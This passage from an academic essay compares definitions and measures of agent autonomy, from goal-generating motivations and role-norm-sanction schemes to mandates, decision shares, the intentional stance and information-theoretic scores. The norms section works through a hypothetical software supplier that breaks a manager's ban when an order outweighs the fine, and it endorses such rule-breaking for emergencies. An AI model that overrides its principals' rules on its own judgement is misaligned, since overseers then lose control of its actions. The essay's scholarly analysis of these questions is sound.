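This is a good argument for distinguishing autonomy from independence, but it doesn't show that autonomy has no degrees. Whether someone has any money is a yes-or-no question, yet some people have much more than others. Similarly, one robot might have two motivations and a library of three goals, while another has fifty motivations and a library of thousands. Luck and colleagues say that an agent either can generate its own goals or can't, but add in brackets that they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation.

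Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, object that Luck and d'Inverno leave out the user. They propose four levels of autonomy, based on how much input a system needs from its user. For systems that need input from time to time, they also suggest a finer measure:

α = (time steps without user input) / (all time steps so far)

A system that needs an instruction every two minutes scores 0.5, and one that needs an instruction every million minutes scores almost 1. At the highest level, a system needs nothing from the user except perhaps its initial goals. A machine that got all its goals from a person could therefore be fully autonomous on this scale but not autonomous at all for Luck and d'Inverno. Kugele and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm clock technically belongs in one of the scale's top two levels.

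A yes-or-no definition also needs a rule for what counts as a motivation, and the thermostat shows that such a rule is hard to write. The thermostat looks like a server agent, since its goal is the householder's. But we could also describe it as having a desire for coolness, whose strength is zero at the target temperature and rises as the room gets warmer. When the strength is above zero, the thermostat generates the goal of cooling the room, and it drops the goal once the room is cool. Under this description its set of motivations is not empty, so it is autonomous.

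Luck and d'Inverno define the robot's hunger in terms of maintaining its power level. They also define the environment as every feature of everything in the world, so a charged battery is a describable state of the environment, just as a target temperature is. This weakens a reply they could make, that a target temperature is such a state and a motivation is not.

Luck and d'Inverno could draw a better reply from Aaron Sloman, whom they cite. He held that a motive's role in processing matters, not how a system represents it. The thermostat's supposed desire for coolness adds nothing to a fixed rule and a target. The robot's hunger competes with its motivation to achieve, so it may respond differently to the same tyres at ten o'clock and at noon. This difference seems real, but a motivation's role in processing can be larger or smaller, so it is hard to see why autonomy would be all or nothing.

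### Who wrote the motivations?

Someone gave the tyre-fitting robot its hunger and chose how quickly that hunger rises, how to score each goal and which goals to put in the library. The question of ownership may therefore have only moved from the goals to the design choices that produce them. *Machine Intentions* sets out the more general objection that a machine's agency derives at most from its designer's, even if the machine sometimes surprises the designer.

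Luck and colleagues say that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside. But they accept that a designer can give it motivations that constrain and guide it, which makes the control "on-board".

They can also say that the designer never told the robot to recharge at noon. An explanation of why it did so has to include what happened that day, as with the learning vacuum cleaner's choice of room. People did not choose their basic drives either, so the robot is not disqualified from being autonomous just because its drives came from outside.

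These replies show that an artefact could be autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, but not that it would be independent of its designer, which Luck and d'Inverno also seem to want. They report Steels's view that most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because the robots are not independent of their designers' control. They then argue that a system needs motivations to be independent and control itself. Motivations may be necessary, but they are not sufficient, because by choosing how fast the robot's hunger rises, the designer can decide almost exactly how low the battery must be before the robot stops work.

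An engineer might also get the same behaviour without a separate list of motivations. In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington describes a robot architecture that generates goals as its drives change, and tests it on a Mars rover example. She models the motivations either separately from the software that plans the robot's actions or implicitly, within the planner's description of the rover's world. If two rovers built in these ways behaved identically, it would be strange to call only one of them autonomous, but if implicit motivations count, it is harder to deny that the thermostat is autonomous too.

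A further difficulty is that "generating" a goal in this account means retrieving it from the library, so the tyre-fitting robot will never have a goal that wasn't there already. d'Inverno and Luck say that an agent cannot be truly autonomous if external sources provide its goals, and they leave the discovery of new goals for the library to future work. The robot's designer supplied both the goals in the library and the preferences the robot uses to choose among them, so they could not defend its autonomy by saying that the designer provides only the options.

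More recent authors often require more than retrieval. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) uses "autonomous" and "agent" almost the other way round. Its autonomous systems pursue goals given to them in advance, and its agents are autonomous systems that can also develop new goals through their own experience. By this standard the tyre-fitting robot is autonomous but isn't an agent. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still treats generating and refining goals as a key aspect of autonomy. It also describes how systems that learn from rewards can find new subgoals by analysing records of their own behaviour. This would let a library grow without a designer listing every entry, but the subgoals would still serve whatever the rewards encouraged.

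One could try to build an agent that starts without motivations. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* notes that, in earlier research on agents' goals (2015), forming a motivator requires some earlier motivator. It proposes algorithms that would let agents with no goals, which merely follow rules, discover that their behaviour looks goal-directed. The chain of motivators would then begin without anyone having installed a desire. But somebody would still have written the rules, and an agent that can describe itself as if it had goals may not really have any.

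Whether a designer installs goals or motivations matters in practice, even if the question of ownership remains open. Suppose a factory owner wants her robot to work through lunch. If it is a server agent, she can give it that goal. If it is autonomous, she has to offer it something that satisfies its motivations, or change them. The autonomous robot is harder to direct, but only slightly harder if she can reduce its hunger remotely.

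## Autonomy as decisions within limits set by others

A factory owner could limit what her tyre-fitting robot does without changing its motivations. For example, she could let it choose when to recharge but require it to ask before stopping the production line. This would be a control mechanism, an explicit arrangement that sets which decisions a system may make and who can overrule it. Some researchers define autonomy by the decisions such an arrangement leaves to the system, so they care less about where the robot's goals came from.

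### Roles, norms and sanctions

Nickles and colleagues describe an autonomous agent as one that chooses its actions "within the bounds of its design objectives". The developer has to decide how much choice to allow. A specification that is too rigid removes choices the agent needs and in effect turns it back into an object, which does whatever other parts of the program call on it to do. A specification that is too loose gives the agent choices its job doesn't require, such as letting a payroll program decide each month whether to pay the staff.

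Weiß, Rovatsos and Nickles (2003), in *Capturing agent autonomy in roles and XML*, write of the freedom that developers want to "concede" to an agent, so on their view an agent's freedom is granted by another party. Their scheme, called RNS for "Roles, Norms, Sanctions", borrows from sociology. An agent takes on one or more roles, each made up of activities. For each activity, the developer sets norms that permit, require or forbid it, and can add sanctions that reward or punish the agent for what it does.

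The main example in the 2002 paper is a role for a supplier, with an activity called "deliver" that has three norms.

| When does the norm apply? | Norm | Condition | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not anyone has made a request | The supplier may deliver | None | None |
| When any agent asks it to deliver | The supplier must deliver | The order is for 100 units or fewer | It loses the role |
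| When an assembly manager asks it not to deliver | The supplier must not deliver | The material is steel | It pays a fine |

The first line lets the supplier choose whether to deliver. The second line requires it to fill small orders from any customer. The supplier can still refuse an order for 150 units, but a customer could get around this by placing two orders for 75.

Under Nickles and colleagues' general rule for prohibitions, the third line makes it wrong to deliver steel when an assembly manager has requested that it not be delivered. The manager can therefore ban deliveries of steel, but this line gives no power to ban copper. The line is easy to misread because their explanation of it reads as if a request for steel made delivering steel wrong.

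The second and third lines can also conflict. If the manager has banned steel and a customer then orders 80 units, the supplier must either deliver the steel and pay a fine or refuse and lose its role. Nickles and colleagues acknowledge that RNS does not help developers find or avoid conflicts between norms, and they count this as one of its two most critical deficiencies. The sanctions happen to settle this case, because a supplier that values its role will deliver and pay the fine. But the developer may never have intended a customer's order to outrank a manager's ban.

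The agents that give the supplier orders have norms of their own. In another example, the assembly manager is allowed to ban steel only if it has a poor rating. In a variant, a member of the board of directors can oblige the manager to issue the ban, and the punishment for refusing is a reprimand. Once the board has decided on this request, the member must make it or be excluded from the board. The board's decision therefore passes through three agents, each of which can disobey and take the consequences.

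Some roles include the power to change norms. For instance, an agent in such a role may replace the supplier's permission to deliver with an obligation, backed by a fine. The supplier would then have less freedom, although its code would be unchanged.

### Norms that an agent can break

A developer could instead enforce the ban on steel by writing code that rejects every steel shipment. In both cases the supplier "must not" deliver steel, but the two methods affect the supplier differently.

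Let A be the set of actions open to the supplier, and let v(a) be the value of action a to the supplier, given its goals. Code that blocks action a leaves the supplier to choose from the smaller set

A \ {a}

A norm with a fine f leaves a in the set but lowers its value to

v(a) − f

Suppose a steel order is worth 500 to the supplier and its best alternative is worth 100. With a fine of 300, delivering the steel is still worth 200, so the supplier breaks the ban. A fine of 450 reduces that to 50, so the supplier obeys. But if someone offers 1,000 for the steel, delivering it is worth 550 after the fine, and the supplier breaks the ban again. The blocking code would stop the shipment at any price.

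These sums assume that punishment is certain. In RNS, some agent has to carry out the punishment. In one example, the agent that can take away a supplier's role is permitted to do so and earns a bonus if it does, but has no duty to. If the supplier expects to escape punishment half the time, it will treat a fine of 450 as a cost of 225 and deliver the original order.

One reason to choose rules that an agent can break is that the people who write the rules for an open system, such as an online market, often don't write the agents that take part in it. They can say what they expect of a stranger's software and penalize violations, but they cannot rewrite the software. Nickles and colleagues also hold that "autonomy, taken seriously, implies autonomy against norms". They contrast RNS with an earlier scheme for managing distributed systems through policies, which was built on the assumption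 that agents always conform and so had no sanctions.

Another reason is that a rule may be wrong for a case nobody considered. If a hospital urgently needs steel to repair its only working lift, the supplier can deliver it and pay the fine. If no fine could make up for the harm, as with a reactor controller that might switch off the cooling, it is better to make the action impossible.

Breakable norms work only on agents with goals that sanctions can affect. A fine deters the supplier because it has goals that money serves, but a fine would not change how a thermostat behaves. Nickles and colleagues consider it an advantage that RNS requires no assumptions about an agent's internal workings. This makes the scheme widely applicable, but a developer who chooses a sanction still has to assume that the agent will want to avoid it. An account of autonomy based on who decides therefore still depends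 partly on the agent having goals, even if it doesn't matter who installed them.

### How large a share of the decision

RNS lets a developer list an agent's freedoms but doesn't combine them into a degree of autonomy. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin wanted a definition that allows for degrees. Their paper *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* begins with the common idea that autonomy is freedom from human intervention. They widen this to freedom from intervention by any other agent, because in a large system of interacting programs the nearest human may be far removed from what a program is doing. They also require the agent to be actively using its capabilities to pursue a goal, since otherwise an undisturbed stone would count as autonomous.

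Barber and Martin distinguish three kinds of intervention, because no agent is free from all intervention. Suppose a bakery's delivery robot is on its way to a customer. Someone could park a van across the road, which changes the robot's environment. Someone could tell it that the road is closed, which changes its beliefs. Or someone could order it to take another route, which intervenes in its decision about how to reach its goal. Barber and Martin treat freedom from the third kind as the primary dimension of autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which its process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by other agents.

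The definition applies to one goal at a time, so Barber and Martin think people should easily agree that a thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room within a temperature range but not in choosing the range. The remaining dispute is over which goal matters more when someone asks whether the thermostat is autonomous overall.

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, describe any arrangement for making decisions by three sets:

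(D, G, C)

D contains the agents that decide, G the goals they make decisions about, and C the agents bound to carry out those decisions. The test case is a group of simulated naval ships, each with one radar and one agent that controls its frequency. Two radars interfere with each other if they are close together and use similar frequencies, and each agent's goal is to keep the interference low.

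An agent is "locally autonomous" if it alone decides how to pursue its own goal and only it must carry out the decisions. It is a "master" if it decides alone and at least one other agent must carry out its decisions. A "command-driven" agent carries out decisions without helping to make them. In "true consensus", two or more agents decide together and are all bound by the result. In their slides *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place these styles on a scale from 0 to 1, with command-driven agents at 0, locally autonomous agents and masters at 1, and consensus in between.

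The definition does not itself fix a number for consensus. But Martin and Barber give each decision-maker in their experiments an equal part in the decision, and Luck and colleagues take the view to be that autonomy is limited in proportion to the number of agents deciding. The natural formula for an agent in D is therefore

degree of autonomy = 1 / n

where n is the number of agents in D. An agent outside D has a degree of 0. A ship that sets its radar's frequency alone scores 1, a ship that decides with one other scores 1/2, and a ship that decides with two others scores 1/3.

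Martin and Barber consider five arrangements for three ships. Applying the formula to each ship's control over its own radar gives these scores.

| Arrangement | Ship 1 | Ship 2 | Ship 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ship decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three decide together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ship 1 commands the other two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ships 1 and 2 decide together, and ship 3 decides alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
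| Ship 1 commands ship 2, and ship 3 decides alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores in the second row suggest that consensus greatly reduces each ship's autonomy, but they leave out its new say over the other ships' radars. Each ship now has a third of the say over all three radars, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, so its total say is the same as when it controlled one radar alone. It has exchanged full control of its own radar for some control over the others, which can be worth having if their signals are the problem. Ship 1's score in the third row also leaves out its control over the other radars. The score is 1, the same as if the ship decided alone, although ship 1 now controls all three radars.

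An equal share of the votes does not always mean equal influence either. Martin and Barber do not specify how a group reaches its decision, so it might vote or negotiate. If the three ships vote by majority and two of them always agree, the third never changes a result despite its 1/3 share, though under a unanimity rule it could block any decision.

A fuller version of their framework lets decision-makers have different strengths, but the difficulty remains. Suppose three agents have two, two and one votes, and a decision needs three votes. Any two agents can pass it together, so the agent with a fifth of the votes has as much influence as each of the others.

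The formula also leaves out how much there is to decide. A ship that chooses alone between two frequencies scores 1, while a ship that chooses jointly with others among thousands of frequencies scores 1/3. The payroll program would presumably score 1 too, even though its programmer settled every step in advance, because the formula counts only the agents that take part in the decision and no other agent intervenes while the program works out what to pay. RNS is more informative here, since it lists what an agent may and may not do.

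### Giving up control by choice

In Martin and Barber's experiments, every ship is able to decide alone but may give up some or all of its control to get better results. An agent proposes a new arrangement, the others accept or reject it, and the agents then confirm the outcome. To choose what to propose, it calculates

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Feasibility is 1 if the agent can communicate with everyone involved and 0 otherwise. Benefit is the expected improvement in performance, and cost includes the communication needed and a penalty for leaving the current arrangement.

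Martin and Barber report that no single arrangement was best in every situation, and that ships that changed arrangements as conditions changed could do better than ships that kept one or switched at random. The ships had the unusual advantage of being able to look up recorded results for every arrangement in every situation, but Martin and Barber also report similar results with a simple set of rules for estimating the benefit. In some situations, then, an agent pursues its own goal better when it has less autonomy.

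Luck and colleagues object that a measure like Barber and Martin's captures independence rather than autonomy. When a ship joins a consensus to reduce interference, its score on that measure falls from 1 to 1/3, but Luck and colleagues would say that the ship is using its autonomy in choosing to join.

Comparing two command-driven ships makes the objection easier to assess. The first agreed to take orders and can stop. In Martin and Barber's system, any ship can dissolve an arrangement just by informing the others, and the experiments assign leaving a shared arrangement a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The second, a hypothetical ship, has code that makes it obey ship 1 permanently. Both ships score 0 for control over their radars, although the first could regain control by leaving the arrangement.

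The measure applies to one goal at a time, so we can also apply it to the decision about who should be in charge. The first ship has full control over whether to stay in the arrangement, and the second has none. This answers much of the objection, provided that anyone who reports the score for the radar also reports this one. It doesn't fully satisfy Luck and colleagues, because they want to know whether an agent generates its own goals, and measuring its share of a decision can't show that.

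### Control over outside influences

Barber and Martin set aside influence on an agent's beliefs, partly because an agent always has to interpret what others tell it, which leaves it free at some basic level. This reason seems too weak. Someone who supplied all of the delivery robot's information about the roads could send it almost anywhere, yet the robot would still score 1 because it alone would decide on its route.

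One way to deal with this is to define autonomy as an agent's control over outside influences on its decisions, whether they come as orders or as information. On this definition, an agent has two parts. The first determines how each message or observation affects the agent's beliefs and goals. The second makes decisions based on those beliefs and goals. The agent is autonomous if it controls the first part.

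A robot firefighter might receive the message "go to the warehouse". If the message comes from its commander, one of the robot's rules might turn the order directly into a goal. If it comes from a passer-by, another rule might record only that somebody wants a robot at the warehouse. The robot could also filter messages by their relevance to its current task or by its trust in the sender. If it loses contact with its commander, or sees a fire that the commander cannot see, it can change its rules and rely more on its own judgement.

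Under this definition, an agent can obey orders and still be autonomous. A robot that follows every order because it has adopted a rule to do so, and could drop the rule, controls the commander's influence on it. Franklin and Graesser's agent that only obeys George isn't autonomous in this sense if it can never change how it responds to him, because it then has no control over his influence.

Control over influences is also different from isolation. If autonomy were only separation from the outside world, a firefighting robot that ignored the alarm would be highly autonomous. But the definition still leaves open what determines when the robot changes its rules. If a designer wrote a fixed procedure for that too, the designer controls how the robot will control its influences. The same problem arose for goals, motivations and learning rules.

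### Choosing at random

Eric Sanchis objects to calling a whole agent autonomous in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007). He points out that even people do not control their internal state or everything they do, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy. He concludes that we should say what an agent is autonomous about.

Sanchis separates "qualities", such as autonomy and intelligence, from "attributes", such as the ability to move between computers. An attribute can generally be reduced to one or more well-defined procedures, so one can always tell whether an agent has it. He thinks a quality has vague boundaries and can be modeled in several ways, and that reducing autonomy to a single model removes its essence.

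In his own model, Sanchis ties autonomy to an attribute. For example, an agent is autonomous about its movement if it has several policies for moving, chooses among them nondeterministically, and can change policy while it runs. An ordinary procedure first selects a policy. A random step then keeps that policy, replaces it with another, or cancels it. Sanchis says the agent "would be a simple program" with only the first step and would behave chaotically with only the second.

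Sanchis built an agent that travelled around a network of Linux computers, collected the names of the users logged in to each, and emailed the results to its user. It could either pick its next computer at random or make a round trip. At each choice, a random step might keep the selected policy, impose the random one, or end the agent's run. Sanchis says this step protects the agent from repeated commands, because nobody can reliably make it move in a particular way.

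That is true, but the agent can't reliably make itself move in a particular way either. The programmer chose the policies and their probabilities, and chance determines the rest. The supplier that breaks a ban because the order is worth more than the fine may be perfectly predictable, but its choice depends on what it is trying to achieve, so it is a better example of self-direction than a random change of route. Sanchis's objection to calling whole agents autonomous is more persuasive, but Barber and Martin already meet it by considering one goal at a time.

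### Who can take the authority back

All of these accounts allow an agent to be autonomous while somebody else sets the limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead counts an agent as autonomous only if no mandate over it is in force, and otherwise as delegated. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf, including its goals, its scope and how much risk it may take. The principal creates the mandate by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. The paper is purely theoretical, so its proposal has to be judged by how well it classifies cases.

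Whether a system is an agent at all is a separate matter, which gives four categories.

| | Somebody holds a mandate | Nobody holds a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets the paper's minimum for an agent | Delegated agent, such as a coding assistant that completes a task for a developer | Autonomous agent, such as a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself |
| The system does not meet it | Delegated system, such as a thermostat with a target that a householder set | Unmandated system |

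A self-driving car counts as delegated, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent is autonomous even if someone else gave it its goal, as long as that person keeps no authority over how it pursues the goal. Who owns the agent doesn't matter either, because an owner may be able to switch it off without having any authority over what it does. For example, a company may run an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. Switching the agent off stops it from running but doesn't revoke its mandate, which is its right to act for the customer.

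The 2026 definition can classify an agent differently from Luck and d'Inverno's. Their tyre-fitting robot generates goals from its own motivations, so they consider it autonomous. Under the 2026 definition, it is delegated if the factory owner has authorised it to fit tyres and can withdraw that authority. Conversely, an agent that never generated a goal could be autonomous under the 2026 definition if nobody retained authority over it.

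The limits on a delegated agent are also firmer than those in RNS. The agent should choose the best action among those its mandate permits, even if a forbidden action would be better overall, and anything outside the permitted set is a violation that no fine makes acceptable. An agent that passes work on can't pass on more authority than it has. If B(i → j) is the set of actions that agent i authorises agent j to take, and B(j) is the set that j may actually take, then

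B(j) ⊆ B(i → j)

If the baker lets her delivery robot spend £20 on a trip and the robot hires a courier, it may let the courier spend £20 or less.

The paper measures how well an agent uses the discretion it has. Let V be the value of an action as judged by the mandate, b\* the action that the agent chose, and b′ the best action that the mandate allowed. The agency loss is

V(b′) − V(b\*)

Suppose the robot misreads its limit of £20 as £2 and avoids a toll road. If the mandate gives the toll road a value of 10 and the slow road a value of 7, the baker loses 3 because the robot used less freedom than she had given it, even though it broke no rule. A developer who writes too rigid a specification in RNS causes a similar loss.

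Under the mandate definition, a delegated agent can become autonomous without any change in its code, goals or choices. Suppose the company that deployed the supplier goes bankrupt and nobody inherits its authority, but the supplier keeps taking orders. The supplier now counts as autonomous. If autonomy means self-direction, nothing relevant has changed, although the bankruptcy does affect who can call the supplier to account. According to the paper, responsibility then rests with whoever currently owns the agent.

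Another difficulty is that the definition classifies each agent as a whole. Suppose a woman agrees to water her neighbour's plants for a week, and the neighbour can cancel at any time. The neighbour then seems to hold a revocable mandate, which would make the woman a delegated agent all week, even while she writes a novel or chooses a school for her children. This is the same complaint Sanchis makes. It would be better to call her delegated in watering the plants and autonomous in everything else.

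### Discretion on loan

A system that makes its own choices within limits can be both delegated and autonomous. "Delegated" describes where its authority comes from and who can withdraw it, while "autonomous", in Barber and Martin's sense, describes who makes the decisions while it holds that authority. The supplier acts for a company that can take away its role, but it alone decides whether to accept an order for 150 units. Castelfranchi's term "executive autonomy" fits this combination well, since it means freedom to choose the means to someone else's goal.

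Leaving out either description could mislead people. A customer who hears only that the supplier is delegated may expect the company to have approved each refusal, and a manager who hears only that it is autonomous may think nobody is entitled to stop it.

A right to revoke an agent's authority also gives little control if nobody can use it in time. If the supplier can accept a thousand orders in the minute before anyone reads its log, the company has delegated those thousand decisions in full, even if it revokes the mandate afterwards. A limit on how many orders the supplier may accept before somebody checks would give the company more control than the right to revoke alone.

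## Defining agents by how they behave

Some researchers define agents by what a system does and what it would do if its circumstances changed, rather than by a stored goal or a written mandate. A customer dealing with the supplier program can use the same kind of evidence. She cannot read its code and may not know what its owner has authorised, but she can see which orders it accepts and try changing her offer.

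### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the system's materials. Someone who takes the design stance works from how its maker designed it to operate. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that chooses actions based on its beliefs and desires.

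Dennett counts a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer leaves her queen undefended. She could not predict the computer's reply from the physics of its chips, and reading its program would take weeks. But if she assumes that it wants to win and that it knows where the pieces are, she can predict at once that it will take the queen.

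In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which can't be explained by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works at all. The descriptions "it switches on when the room reaches the target" and "it wants the room to stay near the target" are about equally simple and lead to much the same predictions.

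An advantage of this view is that nobody has to find a desire inside the machine. But how useful the intentional stance is depends on who is making the prediction. A child who knows nothing about wiring may find it helpful to think that a thermostat wants the room cool, while an engineer can do without the idea. It also isn't enough for the stance to predict well, because a simpler description might predict just as well.

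### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They ignore the design stance and describe a system either as a device, by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it usually acts to achieve.

Let h be a record of the system's behaviour. M_d(h) is the probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, if it is a device. It is an average over many possible rules, weighted by how plausible each rule was beforehand. M_g(h) is the corresponding average over possible goals. If the system was equally likely at the start to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives

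P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule specified a move for each combination of what was in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 combinations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of description allowed occasional departures from the rule or the best route.

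In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 18.16 under the device descriptions and 11.31 under the agent descriptions, with lower values indicating a better explanation. The path was e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940, times as probable if the triangle was an agent, which gives a probability of agency of about 0.999. The triangle was also classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the route needed only 36, because the balloon was hard to reach with a simple rule.

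The calculation classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles and when it followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues think the wall-follower no longer seems like an agent that wants to avoid walls once we notice that it simply turns when it meets one. That seems right, though their calculation could not have shown otherwise, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals it considered. When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well, so a high probability may only mean that the other description did worse.

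In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another, and its classification depended on which agent descriptions were allowed. The device descriptions scored 64.49. The agent descriptions scored 30.30 if they let the triangle change its goal, which made it clearly an agent, and 92.14 if they required it to keep one goal throughout, which made it clearly a device. Allowing changes is reasonable because people often change their minds, but a theory that allowed them freely could explain almost any path as the pursuit of one goal after another. Orseau and colleagues therefore count each change of goal against the agent description.

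For systems outside the grid, they suggest giving more weight to shorter descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, can choose good go moves without searching ahead. The weighting favours describing it as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which is mostly an enormous list of numbers.

However, a mechanical description can include a planning program that works out the best move for a given goal. Anything we can describe as an agent can therefore also be described as a device, and the device description is longer only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising descriptions that need a lot of computation, but if the penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. This may give sensible answers,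 but someone has to choose the penalty, and the system's behaviour doesn't determine what it should be.

### Whether a system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a comparison of this kind is based only on what a system actually does. They imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Because it is ideal for stopping the water, the comparison might class it as an agent. This isn't a very good example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short mechanical description. Their other objection is more convincing. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, every description of its behaviour is short, so there is little to compare.

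"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

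Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that learned of the change over repeated trials would start heading left. It would also head left if q stayed at 0.9 but the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25, since heading left would then usually take it to the right. A clockwork mouse that always headed right would do equally well in the original set-up but would not adapt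 to either change.

Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use experiments like these to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithms are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available. The method can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For instance, if a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

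The definition also helps to tell whether a system affects something on purpose or only incidentally. Kenton and colleagues discuss content-recommending software that may push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Earlier researchers had proposed training such software on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the model was built from past users' data, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the software would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

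### The thermostat and its designer

Miehling and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because it would not correct itself if someone replaced the air conditioner with a heater. Kenton and colleagues also exclude the thermostat on its own, but they count it as an agent when it is considered together with the process that created it. The table compares the two accounts.

| Effect of "on" | The existing thermostat's rule | The rule an informed designer would choose |
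|---|---|---|
| It cools the room | On if T ≥ θ | On if T ≥ θ |
| It heats the room | On if T ≥ θ | On if T < θ |
| It has no effect | On if T ≥ θ | No reason to prefer either rule |

The existing thermostat keeps the same rule in every row, so it is not an agent. The designer's choice of rule depends on what the switch does to the temperature, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. The last row suggests that the designer cares about the switch only for its effect on the temperature.

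Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to systems that learn from rewards. In their view, a policy that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is. If someone changed the rules of go so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's trained policy network would still play to surround territory, although retraining would give it a different style of play. Orseau and colleagues treat the same network as a good candidate for an agent because they consider how it plays the game it was trained on.

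Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This brings back the question of where a system's goals come from, which their definition doesn't mention. It also resembles Russell and Norvig's remark that the intelligence of the self-resetting clock seems to belong to its designer. But including the creation process can make the definition too broad. A blacksmith would have made a different hammer if nails had behaved differently, so the hammer and the blacksmith together meet the definition, although only the blacksmith adapts. Anyone who calls a system an agent "with its creation process" should therefore say which part adapts.

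A thermostat could also pass without its designer's help if it checked every hour whether the room got warmer with the switch on, and reversed its rule if so. It would then work correctly with the heater. These few lines of code are useful because the thermostat can correct the mistake without anyone having to notice it. But like the learning vacuum cleaner, this thermostat follows a longer rule that never changes, so whether it adapts its policy depends on which rule we call the policy.

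### A measure of self-determination

In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) tentatively propose measuring autonomy without reference to goals, by how much a system's next state depends on its own present state rather than on its environment.

The measure uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about X in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

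I(X ; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Let Z(t) be the system's state at time t and E(t) the environment's state. In different letters from those that Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) use in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, the measure is

A_m = I(Z(t+1) ; Z(t) | E(t), E(t−1), …, E(t−m))

Here m is how many steps back the record of the environment goes. The formula measures how much we can learn about the system's next state from its present state if we already know that record.

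Bertschinger and colleagues intend this version for systems that cannot affect their environment, so suppose someone has disconnected the air conditioner and the thermostat only sends its signal. The signal depends only on the current temperature, so once we know the temperature, the previous signal doesn't help us predict the current one, and A₀ is zero.

The thermostat that switches on at 24°C and off at 22°C scores higher. Between those temperatures, its signal doesn't change. If the room is in that range half the time, and the signal is then equally likely to be on or off, A₀ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. But a longer record of the temperature would often show which limit the room reached last, and we could then predict the signal without looking at the thermostat. As m increases, the score falls towards zero.

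*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) reports a similar problem in small neural networks that evolved to follow a path. Some versions of the task required memory. With a record of four steps, networks in those versions scored about one bit, while networks that did not need memory scored about zero. Albantakis suggests that the extra bit is probably information remembered from the environment, and might vanish if the record were longer. With a long enough record, the measure might capture only random noise inside the system.

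Treating memories as outside control just because they came from outside is odd. A woman who avoids a restaurant because of a bad meal ten years ago is less dependent on her immediate surroundings than someone who goes into whichever restaurant is nearest. Albantakis makes much the same point and thinks we should not discount memory altogether. The measure can also give a high score to remembered noise. A box might have a light that normally stays as it is, but each minute has a one in sixty chance of being reset by a coin toss. The box would score about 0.93 bits however much we knew about its environment.

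If a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues leave the environment out:

A* = I(Z(t+1) ; Z(t))

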